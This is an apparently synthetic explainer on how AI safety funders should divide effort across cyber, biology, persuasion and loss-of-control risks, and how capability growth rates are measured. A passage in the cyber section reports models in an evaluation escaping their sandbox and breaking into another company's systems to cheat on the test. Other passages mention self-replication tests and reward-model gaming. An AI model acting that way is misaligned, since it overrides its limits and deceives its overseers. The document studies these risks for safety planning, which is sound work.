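# Should AI safety effort follow the fastest-growing capability or be spread across risks?

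## The choice, and why AI capabilities grow at different speeds

AI safety work is the effort to find out what harm artificial intelligence could do and to prevent it. Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations pay for it. Safety workers test new models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and advise the organizations that would have to respond if something went wrong. They focus mostly on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. A single frontier model can write software, explain virology and argue politics with a voter, so testing all these abilities takes several kinds of specialist.

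An AI safety funder or institute with money for forty researchers must decide how many should study computer attacks, how many biological weapons, and so on. The decision is harder because the capabilities that worry it improve at different speeds. Since 2023, models have become much better at breaking into computer networks, while their effect on what novices can do in a laboratory, or on what voters believe, has at times seemed to grow slowly or not at all.

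One policy, *follow growth*, gives most of the effort to the field where capability is rising fastest. The other, *spread effort*, keeps funded experts in several fields, including those where little seems to be happening, in case the trend changes. Few people defend either policy by name, but arguments for both are scattered across test results, expert surveys and official warnings.

### Four risk domains

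A *risk domain* is a field in which AI could cause serious harm and which needs its own experts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than thirty frontier systems since November 2023, organises its research roughly by risk domain. Much of the evidence on how fast AI capabilities are growing in each domain comes from its measurements.

The cyber domain covers AI that finds weaknesses in software, writes malicious programs or breaks into networks, whether a criminal directs it or it works alone. The chemistry and biology domain covers the help a model could give someone trying to make a chemical weapon or a dangerous pathogen, such as explaining the science, writing a protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) or working out why an experiment failed. Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do, for example through political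 conversations with very large numbers of voters.

Loss of control differs from the other three in that it needs no malicious user. The concern is that an AI system could act against the wishes of the people running it, in ways they cannot stop. Since nobody can safely test for loss of control directly, evaluators test for skills that such a system would need. One of these is self-replication, in which a system gets hold of money and computing power and copies itself onto new machines. AISI lists long software tasks separately, under "autonomy skills", but they belong with loss of control here because a system that cannot work unsupervised for long would struggle to evade anyone.

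Safety work in one domain gives little protection in another. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's testers needed ten minutes to get round the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get round the later model's. Several companies had added new layers of defence in the meantime, and biological misuse is among the categories they defend most heavily. AISI found much less progress for other kinds of malicious request. In data from a public competition in attacking AI systems, a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted (R² = 0.097). A domain that nobody works on will therefore probably stay undefended, however good the models get.

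### Why growth is uneven

The usual explanation starts with how developers train models. A language model first learns from vast amounts of text. Developers then do *post-training*, an important part of which is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

Progress depends heavily on how a model's attempts are scored. A short program can score a *checkable task*, one whose result a computer can verify automatically with little computation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, gives the example of a code patch, which either passes its tests or fails them. The developer doesn't have to show the model how to write the patch. The model makes its own attempts, the program grades the results, and the successful attempts guide the next round of training.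 Because the check takes little computation and needs no human judge, developers can repeat this cycle many times.

The check has to be sound. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a model that solves a maths problem correctly but writes the answer in an unexpected format, so a crude checker marks it wrong. Engineers can fix that. Tasks that call for judgement are harder to check. For these, as *Aryabhata 2* (2026) explains, developers fall back on a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and a model can fool another model more easily than a test suite.

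Hacking, like programming, is easy to grade. In a common exercise, the capture-the-flag challenge, the attacker succeeds by recovering a string of text hidden in a computer system. Grading the laboratory protocols that models wrote took more work. AISI had other models score them from 1 to 10 against a rubric, then had people carry out a selection in a real laboratory to check whether the scores were valid. To measure persuasion, AISI's researchers had to recruit participants and measure their political attitudes before and after a conversation.

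*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that checkable skills are easier to improve. The paper compares four different courses of reinforcement learning on the same base model. All four versions improved at maths and code by similar amounts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the score rose from 58.5 to between 78.0 and 84.2. On one benchmark of open-ended requests, scores ranged from 29.9 to 61.2, and even versions with nearly identical maths and code results scored far apart.

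Automatic checking cannot be the whole reason that checkable skills improve faster. A model that trained on ordinary chat, and never saw a reference answer, did about as well on a standard maths test as one that trained on checked maths problems (79.2 against 79.8). Checkable skills seem to improve under almost any course of reinforcement learning, whereas open-ended ones improve only if the developer gets the training right. The base model was weak, solving 7.7% of the problems from a hard maths competition before the extra training, so the result is only a hint about frontier systems. The gap between checkable and open-ended skills may also close, since researchers are already trying to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check, as in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026).

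Training explains how quickly a skill improves, but the harm the skill can do also depends on physical and social conditions. In August 2026 Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, argued in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that cyber threats have arrived sooner than others because an attacker can conduct the entire operation online and because training favours skills that are easy to validate. A model can produce propaganda in any quantity, but political influence also requires an audience and a presence on the platforms that audience uses. A model can give sophisticated advice about laboratory work, but it cannot supply the biological materials or do the experiments.

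Musheno pictures this as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. AI adds rungs to the ladder, and how much they matter depends on how many the actor already has. The same model may therefore give a novice little help but a well-equipped laboratory a lot.

The evidence on biology fits the picture fairly well. In an AISI study that Musheno cites, people without scientific training who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial in which 153 people did the laboratory work found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed the whole sequence of steps. That trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a modest benefit. AISI also says that in its internal studies novices succeeded at hard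 laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more did better, though keener participants might well consult the model more and do better anyway.

Progress has been faster in expert-level work. Musheno describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used specialised models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, built and tested nearly 300 of them, and found 16 that worked. The project required skilled people, DNA synthesis and a great deal of screening.

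A domain can therefore look slow either because the models' skill has stopped improving or because something outside the model, such as a shortage of materials, is holding back the harm even as the skill improves. A funder who sees only a flat trend cannot tell which is the case.

### What AISI had measured by December 2025

A capability's *growth rate* is how fast its measured performance rises, and evaluators usually give it as a doubling time. Before-and-after figures are easier to compare across domains, so the table gives four from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

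| Risk domain | What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Success on apprentice-level tasks, suited to somebody early in a security career | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Loss of control | Success on software tasks that take a human expert an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Loss of control | Success on 11 simplified self-replication tests | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
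| Chemistry and biology | Score on open-ended biology questions, against a PhD-level baseline of 38% | About 40% below the baseline (2022) | About 60% above it (2025) |

Every capability in the table improved. Biology progressed quickly on written questions, where models went from well below the experts to well above them, but models had more trouble with later stages of the work. In the same round of tests, they could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes) but struggled to design one from start to finish. Self-replication followed a similar pattern. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but worse at copying themselves onto the new machines and staying there.

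Persuasion has no row because AISI plotted how far models shifted people's attitudes against the computation used to train them, not against time. It found that bigger models persuade better, but without dates, a funder could not have used these figures to rank all four domains by speed. The existing rows also use different scales, and how much can be concluded from them is a separate question.

The table is already out of date on cyber. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. The conditions favoured the models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the developers' safeguards were off, no human defenders were on duty, and a misconfigured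 router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

### The two positions in brief

The case for following the fastest-growing capability is that harm arrives first where capability rises first. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Kristin Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, who puts coding and hacking among the areas where AI is improving fastest and points out that most modern infrastructure runs on software. Attacks seem to be rising sharply, as this argument predicts. At the end of November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. ITPro's *AI could soon operate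 without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the count covers attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, so it would also go up if victims became more willing to report attacks or to blame AI.

Time is also short. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects freely downloadable models to match the cyber skills of the Astra models during 2027, because AISI estimates that such models trail the frontier by four to six months. Nobody can recall a model once people can download it. Experts are scarce, so each one who monitors a domain where little is changing is one fewer working on cyber risk, which is growing every month. In December, AISI saw no sign that the acceleration in cyber would slow, according to The Straits Times article *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

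AI skill at hacking also increases other risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, for information that helped them cheat on the test. Musheno treats the episode as a case of hacking ability and loss of control compounding each other. A funder who follows the fastest-growing capability could argue that work on cyber risk would also have helped with loss of control, while one who spreads effort across risks could reply that good network security does not explain why the models set out to cheat.

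The case for spreading effort starts with the fact that past growth rates may not hold. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that its trends are "not guaranteed to continue", though people must take seriously the possibility that they will. A fast-growing capability can slow, and a stalled one can start growing again. Automated AI research could cause such a revival in several domains together. AISI's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, on the use of AI to build AI, warns that automated research could hasten the arrival of both offensive cyber and biological misuse capabilities and could outpace the people who test for them, though it allows that progress might also slow. If biological capabilities did start to grow again, an institute that had let its biologists go could not replace them quickly.

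Growth rates also don't measure how bad the harm would be. Kristin Burnham reports a survey in which 272 experts judged 24 AI risks for 2025 to 2030. Even assuming that governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts gave five of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable but less tangible damage. All five estimates were 11% or 12%, so they give a funder little reason to spend everything on reducing one risk. They don't help much in choosing among the four domains, however, because the survey put cyberattacks and weapons in one category, and Slattery describes another, "dangerous capabilities", as including persuasion, surveillance and help with chemical or biological weapons.

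Some institutions routinely spread their attention across risks. Britain's Turing Institute recently named five priority threats, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*: cyberattacks, democratic instability, misaligned AI, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. Naming more priorities is easy, but working on each one requires paid staff. Someone who prefers to follow growth can accept that trends reverse and that several harms would be terrible, and still object to paying specialists for years to watch a capability that may never advance. Whether that objection holds depends on how much warning there is before a stalled capability starts growing again, and on how long a new team takes to become useful.

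## What a capability growth rate measures

To follow the fastest-growing capability, a funder needs a growth rate for each risk domain and some assurance that the rates are comparable. The best-developed measure covers software and hacking. It is based on the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the 50% version in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and AISI uses a similar method for cyberattacks.

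### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one engineer finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the task counts as one hour long.

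A model then attempts the same tasks, six times each. It works inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to split up a task. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to that decline. If p is the chance that a model succeeds on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when the right-hand side equals zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For the 80% horizon, the left-hand side is about 1.39. A hypothetical model with α = 3 and β = 0.5 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about nine minutes.

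The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes, and the model is usually several times faster than a person. The horizon also hides a good deal of variation among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

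The last step is to calculate one growth rate from many models' horizons. Evaluators take the models that were the most capable when released, plot the base-2 logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted such a line to METR's 80% horizons from 2019 to November 2025 and got a doubling time of 6.8 months, with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 7.8.

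A doubling time converts into growth over a year as follows:

yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

A capability that doubles every twelve months grows twofold in a year. One that doubles every six months grows fourfold, and one that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so when doubling times are short, a small error in measuring them causes a large error in the estimated yearly growth.

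### What AISI and METR have found

AISI's cyber series uses tasks such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and breaking into websites. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take an expert.

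In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. A funder who planned around the November figure would have assumed less than half the yearly growth that AISI estimated three months later. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report.

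The estimate rests on little data for the longest tasks, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more and AISI has few human timings for them. To check whether any one model was responsible for the trend, AISI recalculated the February figure leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is growth of about 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. This suggests the trend doesn't depend on any one model, but the check can't reveal a fault in the tasks, since every model faced the same ones.

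METR's software series shows how much the growth rate depends on the starting date. The table compares the two series. The 50% software figures come from METR (2026), published in January, and AISI calculated the 80% software figure from METR's data.

| Capability | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 80% horizon | AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
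| Cyber, 80% horizon | Since late 2024, before Mythos Preview | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Software, 80% horizon | Since late 2024, before Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Software, 50% horizon | Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Software, 50% horizon | Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Software, 50% horizon | Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17.4 times |

The 50% software rows describe the same field, but their yearly growth factors range from under 4 to over 17. Progress may have sped up, but shorter periods also contain fewer models, which makes the fitted line less certain. Even for the period since 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, corresponds to growth of about 4.8 to 10.7 times a year. The figures for cyber and software since late 2024 are the most comparable, but they are too similar to show which is growing faster.

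The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. In January METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Although the models had not changed, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Errors in the human timings probably affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), allowing for uncertain timings and for people who failed the tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies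 all horizons by the same amount moves the fitted line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for instance if METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

Researchers also disagree about whether to fit an exponential curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve, in which growth eventually levels off, to METR's data and argues that the data alone cannot rule out either shape. METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that small changes in the data can produce almost any predicted ceiling. Either curve summarises past growth, and AISI says its own is not a prediction.

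### How the token budget changes the trend

*Test-time compute* is the computation, often counted in tokens, that a model may use while working on a task. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable across models, but a model that runs out of tokens fails even if it would have finished with more. Working with the testing firm Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). Models solved about 8% of the tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

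A limit on tokens lowers every model's score and also lowers the measured growth rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a person would need, in a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that would take a person twice as long therefore needs between 1.6 and 2 times the tokens. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. This has little effect on an old model's score, because it would have failed those tasks anyway, but a new model loses the tasks that set it apart from its predecessors. The latest points on the chart therefore fall more than the earlier ones, and the line through all the points is too flat.

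AISI estimated that frontier models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours in AISI's earlier results, so the 14-hour figure may be partly an extrapolation. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

A 4.7-month doubling time means about 2.6 doublings a year, or 5.9-fold growth. A slope 60% steeper would shorten the doubling time to just under three months, giving about 4.1 doublings a year, or about 17-fold growth. The second calculation is only illustrative, because AISI fitted the 4.7 months to models since late 2024 but compared budgets on models from the past year. Still, a change in a test setting could change the yearly figure as much as AISI's revision between November and February did.

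Extra compute does not help everywhere. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped gaining from more tokens within its usual budget, though this does not mean that newer models were no better than older ones. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. If that is right, a higher budget raises measured growth in cyber but may not in a domain where models can't tell whether they have succeeded. The gap between the two domains then depends partly on the token budget the evaluator chose. Compute also helps in some fields besides cyber. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks, and raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on maths and academic questions.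 However, the steeper growth trend was found only for cyber tasks.

The budget that matters for risk is the one an attacker would pay for. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 in the Zero Energy test, in which the two Astra models took over a simulated company network. That token count is about 29 times the limit in AISI's time-horizon series, but a criminal gang could easily afford the cost. The steeper trend is therefore probably more relevant for cyber. *CT0* (2026), a paper on an AI model for cybersecurity, argues that a score on a hacking benchmark, reported without its budget, "measures the budget as much as the model". The same applies to a growth rate reported without its budget.

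### When a flat line means a full test

When models solve nearly everything in a test, the next model has little room to score higher. The trend flattens and looks like a *stalled capability*, one whose measured performance has been flat or nearly flat across recent models. Evaluators call this saturation. By May 2026, AISI's cyber tests were nearly saturated. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon, so it can keep measuring growth only by using a limit that understates it.

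METR ran into the same difficulty. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

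A saturated test can also hide the size of a sudden acceleration. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the time horizons of models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it projected that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the whole suite, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Years of projected progress had happened within months, but the suite was too easy to measure exactly how much.

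Evaluators can build harder tests, but models may soon solve them. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test also doesn't give a growth rate, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero and the Astra models got full marks, with no scores in between. A funder who had watched only Zero Energy would have seen no progress until models could solve the whole test.

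If scores on a test stay flat near 100%, the test is probably too easy to register further improvement. If they stay flat near zero, it may be too hard. Flat scores in the middle of the range, on a test with both easier and harder tasks, are much better evidence that the capability itself has stalled.

### No common unit

Even accurate growth rates would be hard to compare across domains. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that claims about how fast AI is improving require an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI capability. Lewis argues that benchmark scores can rank models, but that a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

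AISI scores biology against PhD-level experts, persuasion by how far attitudes move, and cyber by hours of expert work, and these measures can't be converted into one another. Cyber may well be growing faster than persuasion in some useful sense, but the published figures can't establish it.

The time horizon is the most promising candidate for a shared unit, since work in any occupation takes time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied it to self-driving, computer use and other fields, with less robust data, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. *Think Fast* found that doubling times differed too, from 246 days for maths and science to 387 for language and reasoning, and that the category with the longest horizon was not necessarily the fastest-growing. The method suits some risk domains badly, because persuading a voter has no obvious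 duration and much of the time in a biology laboratory is spent waiting for things to grow.

Even within software, a doubling of the time horizon can represent far more progress at one end of the scale than at the other. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated how hard each task was for AI separately from how long it took people. Difficulty hardly rose with length between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

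All these series favour tasks whose results can be checked, and training also improves models most readily on such tasks. Newsroom America reports that in its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The growth rate on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to progress on work that requires judgement.

### From a rising score to a rising harm

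Real settings can weaken the link further. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that task horizons in OpenAI's data on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Real work is messier than a test, and he thinks the gap is widening. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks can overstate models' abilities because their tasks resemble training exercises, and understate them because drawing out a model's best performance is expensive. Naam's evidence concerns research work in a company, where a failed attempt wastes time, whereas an attacker who can try a thousand targets may not mind failing at most of them.

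A benchmark measures at most what AI contributes. It omits the capabilities a particular actor already has and the obstacles that actor faces. Carter Musheno's CSIS article therefore recommends measuring what a model adds to an actor's existing tools and what obstacles remain. An explanation of uranium enrichment, however good, does not supply centrifuges, so a rising score on enrichment questions might matter only for a state that already has them.

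A growth rate for attack skills doesn't show whether attackers or defenders benefit more, because defenders also gain from the same skills. Musheno cites a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the Zero Energy result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

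An imprecise growth rate is still useful within one domain. Even on the slowest estimate in the table, the cyber horizon nearly triples in a year, so anyone responsible for cyber safety can conclude that last year's tests and safeguards need replacing. Deciding how to divide effort between cyber and biology also requires knowing how far each capability is from doing serious harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a criminal gang could carry out a serious cyberattack once models can complete 40-hour tasks. If models can now complete 2-hour tasks and that horizon doubles every 4.7 months, they would reach 40 hours in about 20 months. If the horizon is really 14 hours and doubles every 2.9 months, as the larger token budget might suggest, they would need about four and a half months. Suppose also that a biological capability doubles only every 8 months but is one doubling away from its own danger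 threshold. It would arrive a year before the cyber capability in the first case and three or four months after it in the second. Cyber grows faster in both cases, so allocating money by growth rate alone would favor cyber even in the first case, where the biological danger is closer.

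## How stalled capabilities revive and fast ones slow

The comparison of cyber and biological danger thresholds assumed that each capability would keep doubling at its current rate, but growth rates can change. A *trend reversal* happens when a stalled capability starts growing or a fast-growing one slows down. Either change can leave a funder's specialists working on the wrong risk.

At least four things can revive a stalled capability. Developers can find a better way to train models, or train them to read images as well as text. Engineers can build a better scaffold around an existing model. Progress in one domain can also improve performance in another. A funder needs to know who can make each of these happen and how much warning everyone else would get.

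### New training methods

One well-documented revival is in AI performance on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the ARC Prize foundation designs to be easy for ordinary people and hard for AI systems. In the first set, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few coloured grids that change according to a hidden rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had trained far larger models in between.

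ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 as a reasoning model, which works through many steps before answering. According to ARC Prize, earlier models mostly retrieved methods learned in training, whereas o3 could combine known methods into a new one during the attempt, probably by searching through many lines of reasoning. ARC Prize concluded that a bigger GPT-4 would not have produced the jump.

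Progress had stalled less than the language models' scores suggested. Simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had scored up to 50% years earlier, and by the time of o3 a combination of contest entries that were cheap to run could reach 81%. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version trained without them for comparison. A funder who tracked all kinds of software, not just the leading language models, would have had more reason to expect a breakthrough.

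Scores on the third set, ARC-AGI-3, revived much faster. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. It contains 135 game-like environments with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The table shows scores on ARC Prize's Standard setup, which is the same for every developer. The blogger ddxgz relays the first score, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the second. The third comes from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and the last two come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

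| Model | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Start of June 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By late July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The second score, 1.5%, is more than three times the first, 0.43%, though the two look like a flat line on a chart that runs from 0 to 100. Every later score is at least double the one before. Anyone comparing ratios would have seen growth by June, but on weak evidence, because at such low scores a model can triple its result by finishing a few more levels.

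The models' reasoning gave a second clue. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff downloaded the logs of every public game the two models had played, wrote out a correct strategy for each game, and used AI coding agents to find where the models' reasoning went wrong. ARC Prize later noticed that Opus 4.8 treated a game as a system of objects, where Opus 4.7 had treated it as a picture, and that it succeeded on early levels, though it scored only 1.5%. An evaluator who studies how models fail may see a revival coming before the average score rises much.

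Anthropic has not explained the jump in Opus 5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The site considers targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning plausible causes, and says independent tests suggest narrower gains. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to this kind of game. ARC Prize calls Astra a noticeable step up in frontier capability, but says that its own games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems.

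Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so outsiders usually learn about a new training method when they see the results. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 1.5% to 62.7% in about three months. AISI tests some models before release, which gives it a little extra notice, but it can't see a developer's next training run.

A capability that is getting worse can recover too. In 2022 and 2023 a public competition, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected eleven tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One task told the model to end a famous saying with an unexpected word. Larger models had memorised the saying more thoroughly and tended to give the usual ending. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested a bigger model, trained with about five times as much computation as any in the competition (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022). At the largest size, performance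 had recovered on six tasks and was still getting worse on four. On the remaining task it had improved throughout. The earlier trends showed no sign of the recovery, so extending them would have given the wrong direction for most of the tasks.

For the slower risk domains, the training change to watch is the attempt to extend reinforcement learning to work that no program can check. One method is grading by rubric, in which a person or a model breaks good performance down into specific criteria, such as whether a scientific write-up states its sample size. A separate model scores each attempt against the criteria, and the total becomes the reward in training.

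Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), at the company Inherent, applied this to replicating scientific papers, which requires working out details the original papers left out. They generated the rubrics automatically and report that the judge's scores contain little noise and agree with human assessments. Their model has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by frontier standards, so many more organisations could use this method than could train a frontier model.

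The weak point is still the judge, because a model trained against a faulty judge learns to get high scores from it and may not learn the task. ARC Prize warned in its analysis of o3 that a model that judges reasoning written in ordinary language may fail on unfamiliar problems.

If rubrics prove reliable, biology may lose some of the protection it has had because its work is hard to grade. AISI built its 10-point rubric for laboratory protocols to measure models, but a developer could use a similar one to train them. Outsiders would probably get more warning of this than they did of o3, because researchers are publishing the general method before anyone has shown that it works for dangerous skills, though a company that got it to work could still keep that secret.

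### Images as well as text

A stalled capability can also revive when models can use a new kind of information. People who run into trouble in a laboratory often need someone to look at the problem, so AISI wrote test items that pair a photograph with a question a novice might ask, for example about contamination, an equipment reading, or which colonies in a dish are the right ones. Human experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks.

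Until mid-2025, models gave far worse answers than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could, but then they outperformed the experts for the first time. On text-only troubleshooting, a model had already passed the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%.

One weak skill can explain this pattern. Suppose a model must read a photograph correctly and know what to do about it to answer a question. If it knows what to do 90% of the time but reads the photograph correctly only 30% of the time, it succeeds on about 27% of questions. If it then reads photographs correctly 80% of the time, its success rate rises to about 72%, although it has learned no biology. A capability that depends on several skills can stay low for a long time while most of them improve, then rise quickly when the last one catches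 up.

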